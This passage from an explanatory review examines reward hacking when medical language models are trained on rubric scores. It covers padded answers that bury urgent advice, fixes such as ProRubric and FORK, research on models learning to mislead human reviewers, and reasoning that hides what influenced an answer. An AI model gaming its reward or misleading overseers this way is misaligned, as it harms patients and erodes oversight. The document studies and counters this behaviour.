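To see what the policy had been rewarded for, Mahmoud and colleagues had an AI model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2 percent of the total weight. About half of the weight went to specific statements, 18 percent to lists of items such as symptoms, 11 percent to style and 8 percent to safety disclaimers. Criteria that reward an answer for avoiding something, such as a false claim or an invented detail, made up 8.6 percent. The imbalance is understandable because an expert can list what a good answer should include, but not every way an answer might mislead.

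The policy improved on the criteria that carried most of the weight. It met 42.5 percent of the "include this" criteria, up from 27.6 percent, while its score on the "avoid this" criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Safety disclaimers showed the largest gain, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent.

Longer answers also contained more false claims. When the policy's answer to a given question met more "include this" criteria, it tended to make more claims and more false ones, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. These are correlations from a single training run, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't claim that the rubrics' imbalance caused the decline.

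### Making up for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to how the reward combines the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the medical part of RubricHub with the usual reward, the weighted sum of the criteria met. Averaged over three runs, coverage on HealthBench rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness, the score on physician-written criteria kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness fell similarly in an 8-billion-parameter model, from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's runs, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 after the first 50 of 300 steps.

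The trained model replied to the test message "My baby has a fever." with 10,890 characters, roughly four pages. The reply failed both criteria that physicians had written for this message. The first required a clear emergency referral that was not buried in text. The second required the model to find out what it needed to know to judge the urgency, or to explain what to do in the likely situations. In another case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

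Adding up points can favour such a reply. A made-up rubric for the fever question has 17 points in total. Telling the parent when a feverish baby needs urgent care is worth 5, and six other criteria are worth 2 each: asking the baby's age, giving a temperature threshold, recommending fluids, suggesting light clothing, explaining how to use a thermometer and advising the parent to keep a record.

One answer omits the advice about urgent care but meets the other six criteria, so it scores 12 ÷ 17 = 0.71. A second answer gives that advice, asks the baby's age and states the threshold, but says nothing else, so it scores 9 ÷ 17 = 0.53. GRPO would favor the first answer over the second, even if the grader judged every criterion correctly.

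A model can also earn the easy points more reliably. Deciding whether a baby needs urgent care takes clinical judgment, which a small model often lacks, but almost any language model can recommend fluids.

### Ruling out other explanations

Several other things could have caused the fall in appropriateness, so the researchers changed them one at a time. They also tried different ways of combining the criteria. "Length" is the average number of characters in an answer.

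| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, moderate KL penalty | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, large KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
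| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric (rewritten groups with failure clauses) | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Weighted sum plus an appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric plus an appropriateness criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

The evidence suggests that length alone doesn't explain why the answers were worse. Halving the length limit cut the average answer by 42 percent but barely changed appropriateness. This test is limited, because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. ProRubric's answers are better evidence, because they were longer than the shortened ones and considerably more appropriate.

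A KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the model it started from, didn't solve the problem either. A moderate penalty reduced coverage without restoring appropriateness. A large penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but mainly by preventing the policy from learning much.

The training data can be useful for imitation. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model to imitate RubricHub's published sample answers, it scored 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained model and higher than every reinforcement learning run in the table. Its HealthBench coverage was 35.1, about the same as ProRubric's, but its scores on exam questions fell. RubricHub had chosen each sample answer as the best of six by rubric score. Evidently, a rubric can be good enough to pick a good answer from six ordinary ones and still fail when a policy is trained for hundreds of steps to raise the score.

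The choice of judge matters more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the main scores. A second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave the untrained model 33.7 for appropriateness and the trained one 14.4. A third, Doubao-lite, gave them 78.0 and 69.8. All three judges found a loss, ranging from 8 to 28 points. Doubao-lite comes from the same family as the training grader. After the model was trained, Doubao-lite accepted about 45 percent of the physicians' criteria that DeepSeek rejected, as a share of all such criteria, up from 27.5 percent before. Some of the loss that DeepSeek measured may therefore come from the model learning to satisfy a lenient family of graders.

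Physicians didn't judge these answers. On a separate set of answers that physicians had marked, DeepSeek agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the gap was wider on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). The policies were also small, with 4 or 8 billion parameters. A stronger model might make the urgent decision more reliably but could still bury it in a long answer.

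### Making criteria count together

ProRubric, the remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, keeps what the criteria ask for but stops paying for each one separately. Before training, an AI model sorts a question's criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description. A group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights, and

reward = (sum of the weights of the groups met) ÷ (sum of all the group weights)

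An answer meets a group only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each description also ends with a failure clause, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that rules out credit for the whole group.

In the fever example, suppose the rubric groups the advice about urgent care with the baby's age and the temperature threshold, and makes that group worth 9 points. Fluids and clothing form a second group worth 4 points, and the thermometer and the record form a third, also worth 4. The answer without the urgent advice now earns only the points for the last two groups, or 8 ÷ 17 = 0.47. The answer with it earns the points for the first group, or 9 ÷ 17 = 0.53, so it scores higher.

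Grouping also changes which improvement pays best. If criteria are met independently of one another, then

value of meeting a criterion more often = (group's weight ÷ total weight) × (chance of meeting all the others in the group)

Suppose the policy gives the urgent advice 20 percent of the time and meets each of the other two criteria in that group 90 percent of the time. Under the weighted sum, giving the urgent advice more often adds 2.5 times as much reward as an equal increase on either of the others, because it carries 5 points and they carry 2 each. When the three are scored as a group, the ratio rises to 4.5, because the increase is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the group's share for the urgent advice and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for either of the others.

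ProRubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8, and coverage rose as well. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them reached 34.9. Giving the grader the whole checklist and asking for a single mark reached 36.7, which fits the better result that Gunjal and colleagues got from an overall mark. In all these methods, no criterion earns points on its own. Putting all the criteria into a single group gave 36.9, but in about two-thirds of batches, all the answers to a question then received the same reward, so those batches provided no training signal for GRPO.

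All of these scores are far below the untrained model's 54.1. One reason is that the points from each group are added together. In a published example, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and the rubric's 32 criteria total 233 points. ProRubric sorts the criteria into emergency recognition (59 points), possible diagnoses (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that met every criterion except those for emergency recognition would earn 174 of the 233 points, or 75 percent.

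The groups can also be too strict. An answer fails the emergency group if it presents the accident as non-urgent or if it leaves out advice about not eating or drinking. An answer that sends the patient straight to hospital but doesn't mention food therefore gets the same zero for that group as one that tells the patient to wait.

In rubric-free comparisons with the untrained model, DeepSeek preferred ProRubric's answers in 67 percent of the pairs where it had a clear preference, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80 percent. ProRubric clearly improves on the weighted sum, but it's uncertain whether the trained model is better than the untrained one.

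Benchmarks also differ in how they combine criteria into a score. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese clinical cases, contrasts its own scoring, which uses thresholds and requires criteria to be met jointly, with HealthBench's, where meeting one criterion can make up for missing another.

### Making unnecessary sentences cost something

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Eat Your Precision*. The usual reward measures coverage, which is how much of the desired content an answer includes, but not precision, which is how much of the answer is worth reading. Their method, FORK, adds precision to the reward.

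An AI grader splits the answer into units of about one sentence and matches each unit to the criteria it helps meet. Each criterion has one point of credit, which its matching units share equally. If three sentences all recommend fluids, each gets a third of a point, so repetition makes each sentence look less necessary. The grader then sets a threshold and counts any unit with less credit as unnecessary. It also checks each unit for factual errors.

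precision = (units that are both necessary and correct) ÷ (all units)

reward = (1 + β²) × precision × coverage ÷ (β² × precision + coverage)

With β = 1, precision and coverage count equally, and a larger β gives more weight to coverage. Suppose 5 of an answer's 10 sentences are necessary and correct, so its precision is 0.5, and its coverage is 0.6. Its reward is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 1.1 = 0.55. If the model adds 10 sentences and only one is necessary and correct, coverage rises to 0.7 but precision falls to 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3. The reward falls to 0.42, whereas a reward based on coverage alone would have risen.

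Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same medical questions as Mahmoud and colleagues but with a different grader. GPT-5.4, which did not see the rubric, then compared each trained model with the untrained one. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model won.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Length | Win rate | Win rate on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
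| None (untrained) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – | – |
| Coverage alone | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Coverage, with new criteria added during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 8,736 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Coverage plus two general criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| Preference over the untrained model's answer | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

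On HealthBench, the win rate was 74.1 percent with FORK, compared with 7.1 percent with coverage alone and 22.1 percent with the best of the other coverage rewards. FORK kept most of the gain in coverage with answers less than half as long.

The coverage reward taught the model to keep answering after it had finished. Asked about coughs and allergies, it answered, signed off with "Stay well!", then began a more detailed answer, and later another. It recommended the same three antihistamines four times. Each restart gave it another chance to mention something on the checklist, and it lost no points for repeating itself. The same thing happened in science. A model correctly calculated the work done by a force around a closed loop, then added a "verification" step that wrongly called the force conservative, which would make the work zero. It ended by repeating the original, correct answer.

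FORK's advantage over simpler methods is less certain. One alternative rewarded an answer whenever the grader preferred it to the untrained model's. This method won nearly as often as FORK, although its coverage was lower, and it did slightly better than FORK on HealthBench when the judge's prompt was worded differently (89.4 against 88.6 percent). The main test also favours FORK somewhat, because the judge rates factual correctness and conciseness, which are close to what FORK trains. FORK avoided the damage that the coverage reward did, but it didn't make answers more accurate. Its model scored 4.81 out of 7 on factual correctness, about the same as the untrained model's 4.90.

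A more serious weakness is that the definition of "necessary" depends on the rubric. If the rubric omits an important drug interaction, a sentence warning about it matches no criterion and counts as padding.

This matters less when there is a source document to check against. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4o extracts the factual claims from each conversation and each note. Precision is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports, and recall is the share of the conversation's claims that the note includes. The reward is

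reward = 10 × 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In one version, any note whose combined score was below 0.6 got no reward, which shortened training from three passes through the data to two. On conversations from a different dataset, the standard version raised precision from 0.886 to 0.908 and recall from 0.652 to 0.697, so the model included more without inventing more. GPT-5 preferred the new notes for completeness and brevity, and rated the two models about equally on factual accuracy. But the reward doesn't weight claims by importance, so leaving out a patient's penicillin allergy lowers the score no more than leaving out the name of the patient's employer, if each counts as one claim.

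### Better criteria and shorter answers

A rubric can also include the missing criteria from the start. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, grouped thousands of physician-written HealthBench criteria by meaning and distilled them into 29 that apply to many questions. Some target the faults that RubricHub's rubrics mostly ignore, including invented clinical details, harmful advice and long or redundant answers. For each question, an AI model rates how relevant each criterion is and keeps about 11 or 12 of them. Then

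reward = (good criteria met − bad criteria met) ÷ (number of criteria kept)

Adding up rubric criteria doesn't always produce long answers. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues trained a model with a reward that counted every criterion equally, and its answers averaged 364 tokens, compared with 683 for the original model. Training on physicians' own criteria for each question also shortened answers, to 425 tokens. The tasks may be part of the reason. The training used HealthBench's health data tasks, which include writing up notes, where short answers are more natural than in advice to a worried parent.

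One task was to reformat a few facts about a child's ear infection as a clinical note. The original model added examination findings nobody had reported, such as a bulging eardrum, while the trained model kept to the facts. Across the health data tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.345 on physicians' criteria with Health-SCORE and 0.321 with rubrics that an AI model had written for each question. Health-SCORE's criteria came from the same benchmark, so this comparison favours it, but it also did best on a separate Chinese dataset.

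Reusable criteria can be wrong for a particular patient. One of the 29 reads, "The answer should provide a combination therapy." If the selection step kept it for a patient who needs only one drug, the reward would favour overtreatment. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues warn that shorter answers don't rule out reward hacking, because a model can still learn to use stock phrases and needless disclaimers.

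Some developers now correct scores for length directly. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula that HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark built from clinicians' chats, uses:

adjusted score = rubric score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

The rubric score normally runs from 0 to 1. The constant c is 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional and 0.0000784 for HealthBench-Hard, so every extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by 2.9 percentage points on the first and 7.8 on the second. Answers under 2,000 characters gain points. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), which also uses HealthBench Professional, the correction applies to each answer before averaging, and only the final average is limited to between 0 and 1. A very long answer can therefore score below zero and lower the average.

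Correcting scores for answer length can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench-Hard, KMed-31B scores 25.3 after the correction and GPT-5.6-sol scores 41.2. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6-sol's about 1,700, which implies that KMed-31B led before the correction, by roughly 41.7 to 38.9.

Even with the smaller constant, applying the length correction to the averages from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* would lower the trained model's coverage from 32.1 to about 4 and the untrained model's from 26.6 to about 24. That would have revealed the problem without physician-written criteria. But the correction penalizes necessary and needless paragraphs alike. If it were used as a training reward, a policy would score higher by dropping any advice whose length penalty exceeded the points it earned. With the larger constant, the penalty for about 640 characters would cancel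 the gain from meeting a criterion worth 5 percent of the rubric.

### Why did writing and dialogue suffer less?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained models for science, everyday dialogue and writing. It scored 200 answers in each field on four general criteria: whether the answer deals with the main request first, suits the user, leaves out padding and repetition, and separates what is known from what is uncertain. Training with the weighted sum lowered this score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

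Dialogue answers got worse, but mostly on the padding criterion. When DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-luna compared whole answers without a rubric, both preferred the trained model's, apparently because the added content outweighed the extra length in their judgments. An overlong answer about travel plans can still be useful, but a medical answer is of little use to a parent who stops reading before the advice to call an ambulance.

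The rubrics differ too. When the researchers edited untrained models' answers, just naming a checklist item raised the reward by 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue and a negligible amount in writing. A writing model therefore has less to gain from empty mentions. This doesn't explain why writing improved, because its rubrics still rewarded material that nobody had asked for. The researchers suggest that writing models may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end. But in their test, equal amounts of added material had much the same effect on the reward in either position, so the improvement remains unexplained. Writing also started from the lowest score of the four fields, which left it the most room to improve.

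### Missing criteria, addition or precision?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to what rubrics leave out, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up the criteria, and Ryu and colleagues attribute it to the lack of a precision term. Each explanation has some experimental support.

Adding one criterion, that the answer stay on topic and suit the user, raised appropriateness under the weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2. ProRubric alone raised it to 36.8, and the two together raised it to 43.1. Missing criteria and summing the scores therefore each seem to explain part of the loss, and fixing both recovered about 60 percent of it. However, the new criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so some of its benefit may come from training on what the test measures.

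Ryu and colleagues gained much less from adding criteria. They added one against unnecessary content and one against false claims, and the win rate on their own test questions rose only from 3.1 to 4.3 percent. The weights may explain the difference. In the first experiment, the new criterion made up between a sixth and a third of the total weight. If Ryu and colleagues' two criteria had ordinary weights in a list of 30, they would together make up about 6 percent of the total, and an answer could fail both and make up the loss by meeting a few more of the other criteria.

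Tripling the weight of critical criteria had no benefit, which counts against the view that easy points outweigh the vital one. In the fever example, tripling the weight of the urgent advice would put the answer that includes it well ahead, at 0.70 against 0.44. More likely, a policy can give the advice and then keep writing to collect every other point. The extra text buries the advice, and neither weighted sum deducts points for that. The most convincing part of the three explanations is therefore that adding material loses few points.

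FORK penalizes extra material most directly, and its answers usually beat the untrained model's in comparisons made without a rubric. But nobody has measured how appropriate those answers are by the physicians' criteria, or compared FORK with ProRubric on the same model. Neither method can supply a decision that the rubric's writer forgot, because ProRubric can only group the criteria it receives, and FORK would count a sentence giving the missing advice as unnecessary.

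## Why is reward hacking hard to notice in medicine?

A four-page reply about a baby's fever can't be checked for reward hacking the way a program can. Reward hacking often leaves evidence in code. If a model is rewarded for passing tests and skips one, anyone who opens the file can find the line that skips it. Anyone can also run the program on new tests.

People who review programs in a hurry can miss errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) trained a model to write programs and rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, which imitated the quick checks that human reviewers tend to make. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Ten students then had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and could try it on their own tests. They misjudged 31.3 percent of the programs the model wrote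 before this training and 45.7 percent of those it wrote afterward. The researchers could identify the wrong programs by running all the tests for each problem, about 34 on average, but medicine has no equivalent set of tests.

### Physicians disagree about the same answer

The closest substitute for a full set of tests is a group of physicians. For HealthBench, 186 physicians judged whether answers met particular criteria, usually with two physicians judging each answer on a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians split in 22.5 percent of 29,511 cases. With only two votes, a split leaves no majority. The physicians disagreed more often on criteria about emergency referrals (25.8 percent) and asking for missing context (30.0 percent), the two decisions that the long reply about the baby's fever got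 wrong.

Differences in how strict physicians are accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in their verdicts and differences between criteria for 15.8 percent, which left 81.8 percent unexplained. The most useful clue was missing information in the question. Physicians disagreed in 28.0 percent of cases where the question was incomplete or ambiguous, compared with 13.4 percent where only the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2 percent where nothing was. Clearer, more complete questions could therefore remove some of the disagreement, but missing or ambiguous information explains only about 3 percent of the variation.

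Physicians also disagreed far more often about doubtful answers than about good ones. They disagreed in 38.5 percent of cases in the lowest quality group and in 1.9 percent of those where nearly all verdicts were favourable. This is partly because Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality with the same verdicts. Even so, the pattern suggests that reward hacking is hard to notice, because a policy that has learned to meet half of a compound criterion will write many doubtful answers, which are the ones physicians are least likely to agree about.

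AI graders agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a pipeline for building clinical language models, compared one grader's verdicts with those of physicians in HealthBench. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, compared several graders with a smaller set of the same physician verdicts. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had experts and AI graders mark the same answers to 101 law and finance tasks. All three papers measure agreement with balanced F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. Perfect agreement scores 1.

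| Test | Experts with one another | AI graders with experts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, all physician verdicts (*MeditronFO*) | 0.672 | 0.698 |
| HealthBench, 52 cases (*JHealthBench-L*) | 0.728 | 0.667–0.674 |
| Law and finance (Akyürek and colleagues) | 0.813 | 0.765–0.802 |

Developers can reasonably take these figures as support for using AI graders. The figures also mean that when one physician rejects credit the grader gave, a second physician might well have agreed with the grader.

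In the Japanese test, two physicians marked 78 cases with the same rubrics, and their scores for whole answers differed by 0.235 on average, where full marks is 1. That is more than twice the gain of about 0.10 that Mahmoud and colleagues got on HealthBench from training with a strong grader.

Much of the noise in physicians' judgments cancels out over many answers. If physicians mark 77 percent of criteria as met for one model and 72 percent for another, about 600 independent judgments of each model are just enough to distinguish the difference from chance. Physicians can therefore detect a decline across a large test much more reliably than they can spot a single hacked answer.

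### Late outcomes and untried treatments

Patient outcomes could settle some of these disagreements, but they arrive late and depend heavily on how ill the patient was. The AI Clinician's reward, for example, was survival at 90 days. Suppose a hacked policy raises mortality in sepsis from 20 to 22 percent, or one extra death for every 50 patients. A randomized trial would need about 6,500 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this increase, so the staff of a single intensive care unit would be unlikely to notice it.

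Hospital records are easier to obtain than trial data, but they can make a harmful policy look good, as the estimates for never treating sepsis showed. Park and colleagues suggest that outcomes in their sepsis records may have depended more on unrecorded features of the patients, or on chance, than on the doses. If so, an analyst who adjusts for everything in the records could still credit a policy for good results that came from having healthier patients.

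Medical records never contain the result of a treatment the patient did not receive. A programmer can run the old and new versions of a program on the same input and compare the results, but a doctor can't both give a patient a vasopressor and withhold it at the same moment. If a patient dies after receiving the dose a policy recommended, nobody can check whether the usual dose would have saved her. By comparing groups of patients, a trial can show that a policy does harm overall, but not which of its recommendations did the harm.

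### Missing advice and rare failures

Missing advice gives the reader nothing to check, unlike a false statement. A parent has no reason to distrust a reply that fails to mention that a feverish baby needs urgent care, or that mentions it only after three pages of text.

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) argues that harm from chatbots is probably underreported, because hardly anyone will search a patient's chat history after a catastrophe. It estimates that 43 million Americans ask chatbots medical questions each month, and most of them have no clinician checking the answers for gaps. The argument is plausible, but the known cases are mostly anecdotes from news reports and social media, so the size of the problem is unknown.

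Some failures are also too rare to appear reliably in a sample. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a physician who reads 300 answers has a 74 percent chance of seeing no dangerous ones.

Some kinds of dangerous error are common in only one part of medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings from more than 736 clinicians on answers by 13 language models. The clinicians scored each answer from −2 to +2 on harmlessness and accuracy, and an answer counted as dangerous if it scored −1 or lower on either. Almost no answers were dangerous in general surgery and endocrinology, compared with 38.2 percent in pathology and 89.9 percent for electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The paper also gives failure rates of 35 to 53 percent for individual models on electrocardiograms, so the exact rate is uncertain, but it is high by either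 measure.

An average score can hide such a weakness. If a model fails on half of all electrocardiograms, and electrocardiograms make up 2 percent of a test, those failures lower its overall score by one percentage point. Elhassan and colleagues did not study reward hacking, and most of these failures probably reflect lack of skill. But if a policy learned to exploit its grader in one specialty, the exploitation would be just as hard to detect from the average.

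### Can a fluent answer win over reviewers?

Reviewers may also approve of hacked answers because they like them. Elhassan and colleagues had clinicians choose the better of two answers without knowing which model wrote either. Length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than their own ratings of harmlessness and accuracy did. Clinicians can reasonably value clarity and completeness in medical advice, but a model can therefore win such comparisons without being safer. The model clinicians preferred most, GPT-OSS-120B, received failing marks for harmlessness in 18.0 percent of ratings, compared with 5.0 percent for the model in third place. The two models answered different sets of questions, so this comparison is rough.

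The evidence that clinicians favour length is mixed. In *MedArena* (2026), where clinicians compared answers to their own questions, the preferred answers had a median of 4,386 characters and the others 3,804. Length no longer had a clear effect on preference after adjustment for other features, although bold text and lists did. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors who revised AI drafts for patients complained that the drafts turned one or two sentences of advice into several paragraphs.

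AI judges seem to favor longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared answers to the same question, controlling for which model wrote them. Answers twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher on average, and 3 places higher in one set of longer conversations. Some of the longer answers may have been better, but a judge with this tendency would also reward the padding that rubric training produces.

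Apparent authority affects clinicians more clearly than length does. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rates were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Few real products would be wrong so often, so these figures are better evidence of how far people can be misled than of how often it happens.

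Citations can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But in 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. When physicians thought none of the sources supported the system's answer, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The physicians themselves judged whether the sources supported the answer, so some of these wrong answers may have been more plausible to begin with.

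Patients have even less basis for judging medical answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 300 people without medical training short answers written by either doctors or an older language model. Four physicians had sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. Participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they would be inclined to follow them. The low-accuracy answers averaged 40 words and the doctors' 47, so length can't explain their appeal. "Low accuracy" included answers that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" correct, which makes the participants' trust somewhat less alarming.

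All these studies measure how people respond to wrong advice. They do not test whether training makes a model better at giving it persuasively. Wen and colleagues tested this in the other half of their experiment. A model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Reviewers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In one version, reinforcement learning barely changed how often the model was right, but the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. The trained model had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the story.

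Later work has cast doubt on this result. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the training program cut each story to a small fraction of its length. In about 87 percent of examples, the remaining text was not enough for the model to work out the answer. The reward model, which scored the arguments, was not given the story. With full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent and the reward hacking disappeared. When the researchers used the newer model with cut stories, accuracy hardly improved, yet the hacking did not return, so the missing text cannot be the whole explanation. They repeated only one of the three original set-ups and used no human reviewers.

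The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it is less reassuring about medicine, where missing information is normal. A chatbot and its grader both have only what the patient typed. If the chatbot wrongly guesses that a rash is harmless, the grader can judge how convincing the explanation sounds but cannot look at the rash.

### Does the model's written reasoning reveal the exploit?

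A reviewer might hope to find the exploit in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues tested how openly models report what influenced them. They added hints that favoured a particular option, such as a suggestion from the user, to 1,804 multiple-choice medical questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint.

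GPT-4o acknowledged the hint in 20 to 30 percent of these cases, while QwQ-32B, which its developers had trained to reason at length, did so in up to 84 percent. On average, models acknowledged the hint less than 10 percent of the time when it referred to their own earlier response or took the form of background data about the question. An AI model classified the responses as acknowledging the hint or not, and people checked some of the classifications. All the models tested are now old, and newer ones may acknowledge hints more or less often.

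A model can also report a hint more easily than an exploit it learned in training, because the hint is in the prompt. A policy that has drifted toward long answers over hundreds of training steps may have nothing similar to report. Its reasoning could be a sincere discussion of fever and fluids and still lead to a reply that buries the urgent advice. The exam-trained model in *Med-RLVR* poses a different problem because it often chose its answer first and wrote the explanation afterwards.

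Reading a model's reasoning may not help physicians much. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a biased AI answer seldom improved on their first diagnosis, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of the biased answer. However, the estimates are extremely imprecise, so the size of the effect is largely unknown.

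### How hospitals gamed a waiting-time target

Medicine had trouble with proxy rewards long before it used AI. In 2000 the British government announced that by the end of 2004 nobody should spend more than four hours in an English emergency department. The target used waiting time as a proxy for prompt, good care.

Thomas Locker and Suzanne Mason detected the response to the four-hour target about five years after the target was announced. In *Analysis of the distribution of time that patients spend in emergency departments* (2005), they plotted how long patients stayed and found a sharp peak just before four hours. An average would have hidden the peak, but they could plot the full distribution because every visit had a recorded start and end. In *What's measured is what matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described a clearer case of gaming, in which patients waited in ambulances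 outside because the clock started only when they entered the department.

The peak in the waiting times could not show whether the target had harmed patients, and it took much longer to find that out. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and led doctors to admit more people to hospital, some of them probably just to meet the target. They also estimated that deaths fell by 14 percent. Some hospitals plainly gamed the target, yet on this evidence patients did better with it than without it.

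### What helps in medicine, and how law and finance compare

Medicine also has resources that most fields lack. Clinical guidelines give reviewers a standard that does not come from the grader or the rubric, at least for common conditions. Disease registries record what happened to large numbers of patients, and hospitals have systems for reporting incidents. Shared records let outsiders rebuild the AI Clinician and find the patients for whom its advice looked dangerous. These resources are most useful when a record links the advice to the patient, which a hospital system can provide but a public chatbot usually doesn't.

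Randomized trials are medicine's greatest advantage in noticing reward hacking. In one, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model from Google. They reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5 percent of its responses, many of them mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. Cardiologists working with the model usually caught its false statements and made fewer errors overall than those without it. The 6.5 percent figure leaves out any false statements the cardiologists failed to notice. Still, the trial shows specialists correcting a real system, whereas those in the mammogram experiment followed a deliberately faulty one.

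Law and finance have the same difficulty with answer keys and fewer ways around it. For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues had 182 professionals write 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. Each criterion had to test one thing and be objective enough for most readers to reach the same verdict. A second expert accepted 93.9 percent of the criteria as valid, but experts still disagreed about whether particular answers met them. When two experts judged this, their agreement beyond chance was only 0.589 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The corresponding figure for the two physicians in the Japanese test was 0.512.

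Unlike RubricHub's rubrics, PRBench's include negative criteria, with weights down to −10, for faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. A policy trained on PRBench's rubrics would lose points for at least some of the unnecessary material that RubricHub's don't penalize.

Outcomes are harder to use in law and finance than in medicine. A lawsuit can take years, many disputes end in private settlements, and the law differs from place to place. PRBench's questions cover 114 countries and territories. Investments gain or lose value every day, but a gain or loss doesn't reliably show whether the recommendation was sensible. In both fields, as in medicine, the client never sees what would have happened with a different choice, and randomized trials of professional advice are rare.

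Akyürek and colleagues found that models tested on PRBench often reached correct conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning. A reward that checked only the conclusion would reinforce that reasoning. The researchers only tested models on PRBench and didn't train any on it, so their results don't show whether models hack rewards in these fields.

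## Which checks can be run before and during training?

Readers of finished answers will miss much reward hacking, but developers can also test a reward before training on it and compare successive versions of the model as it trains. Researchers have developed these methods mainly for language models that an AI grader scores with a rubric. For sepsis policies, the nearest equivalent is to inspect simulated patients one at a time.

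### Editing answers and watching the reward

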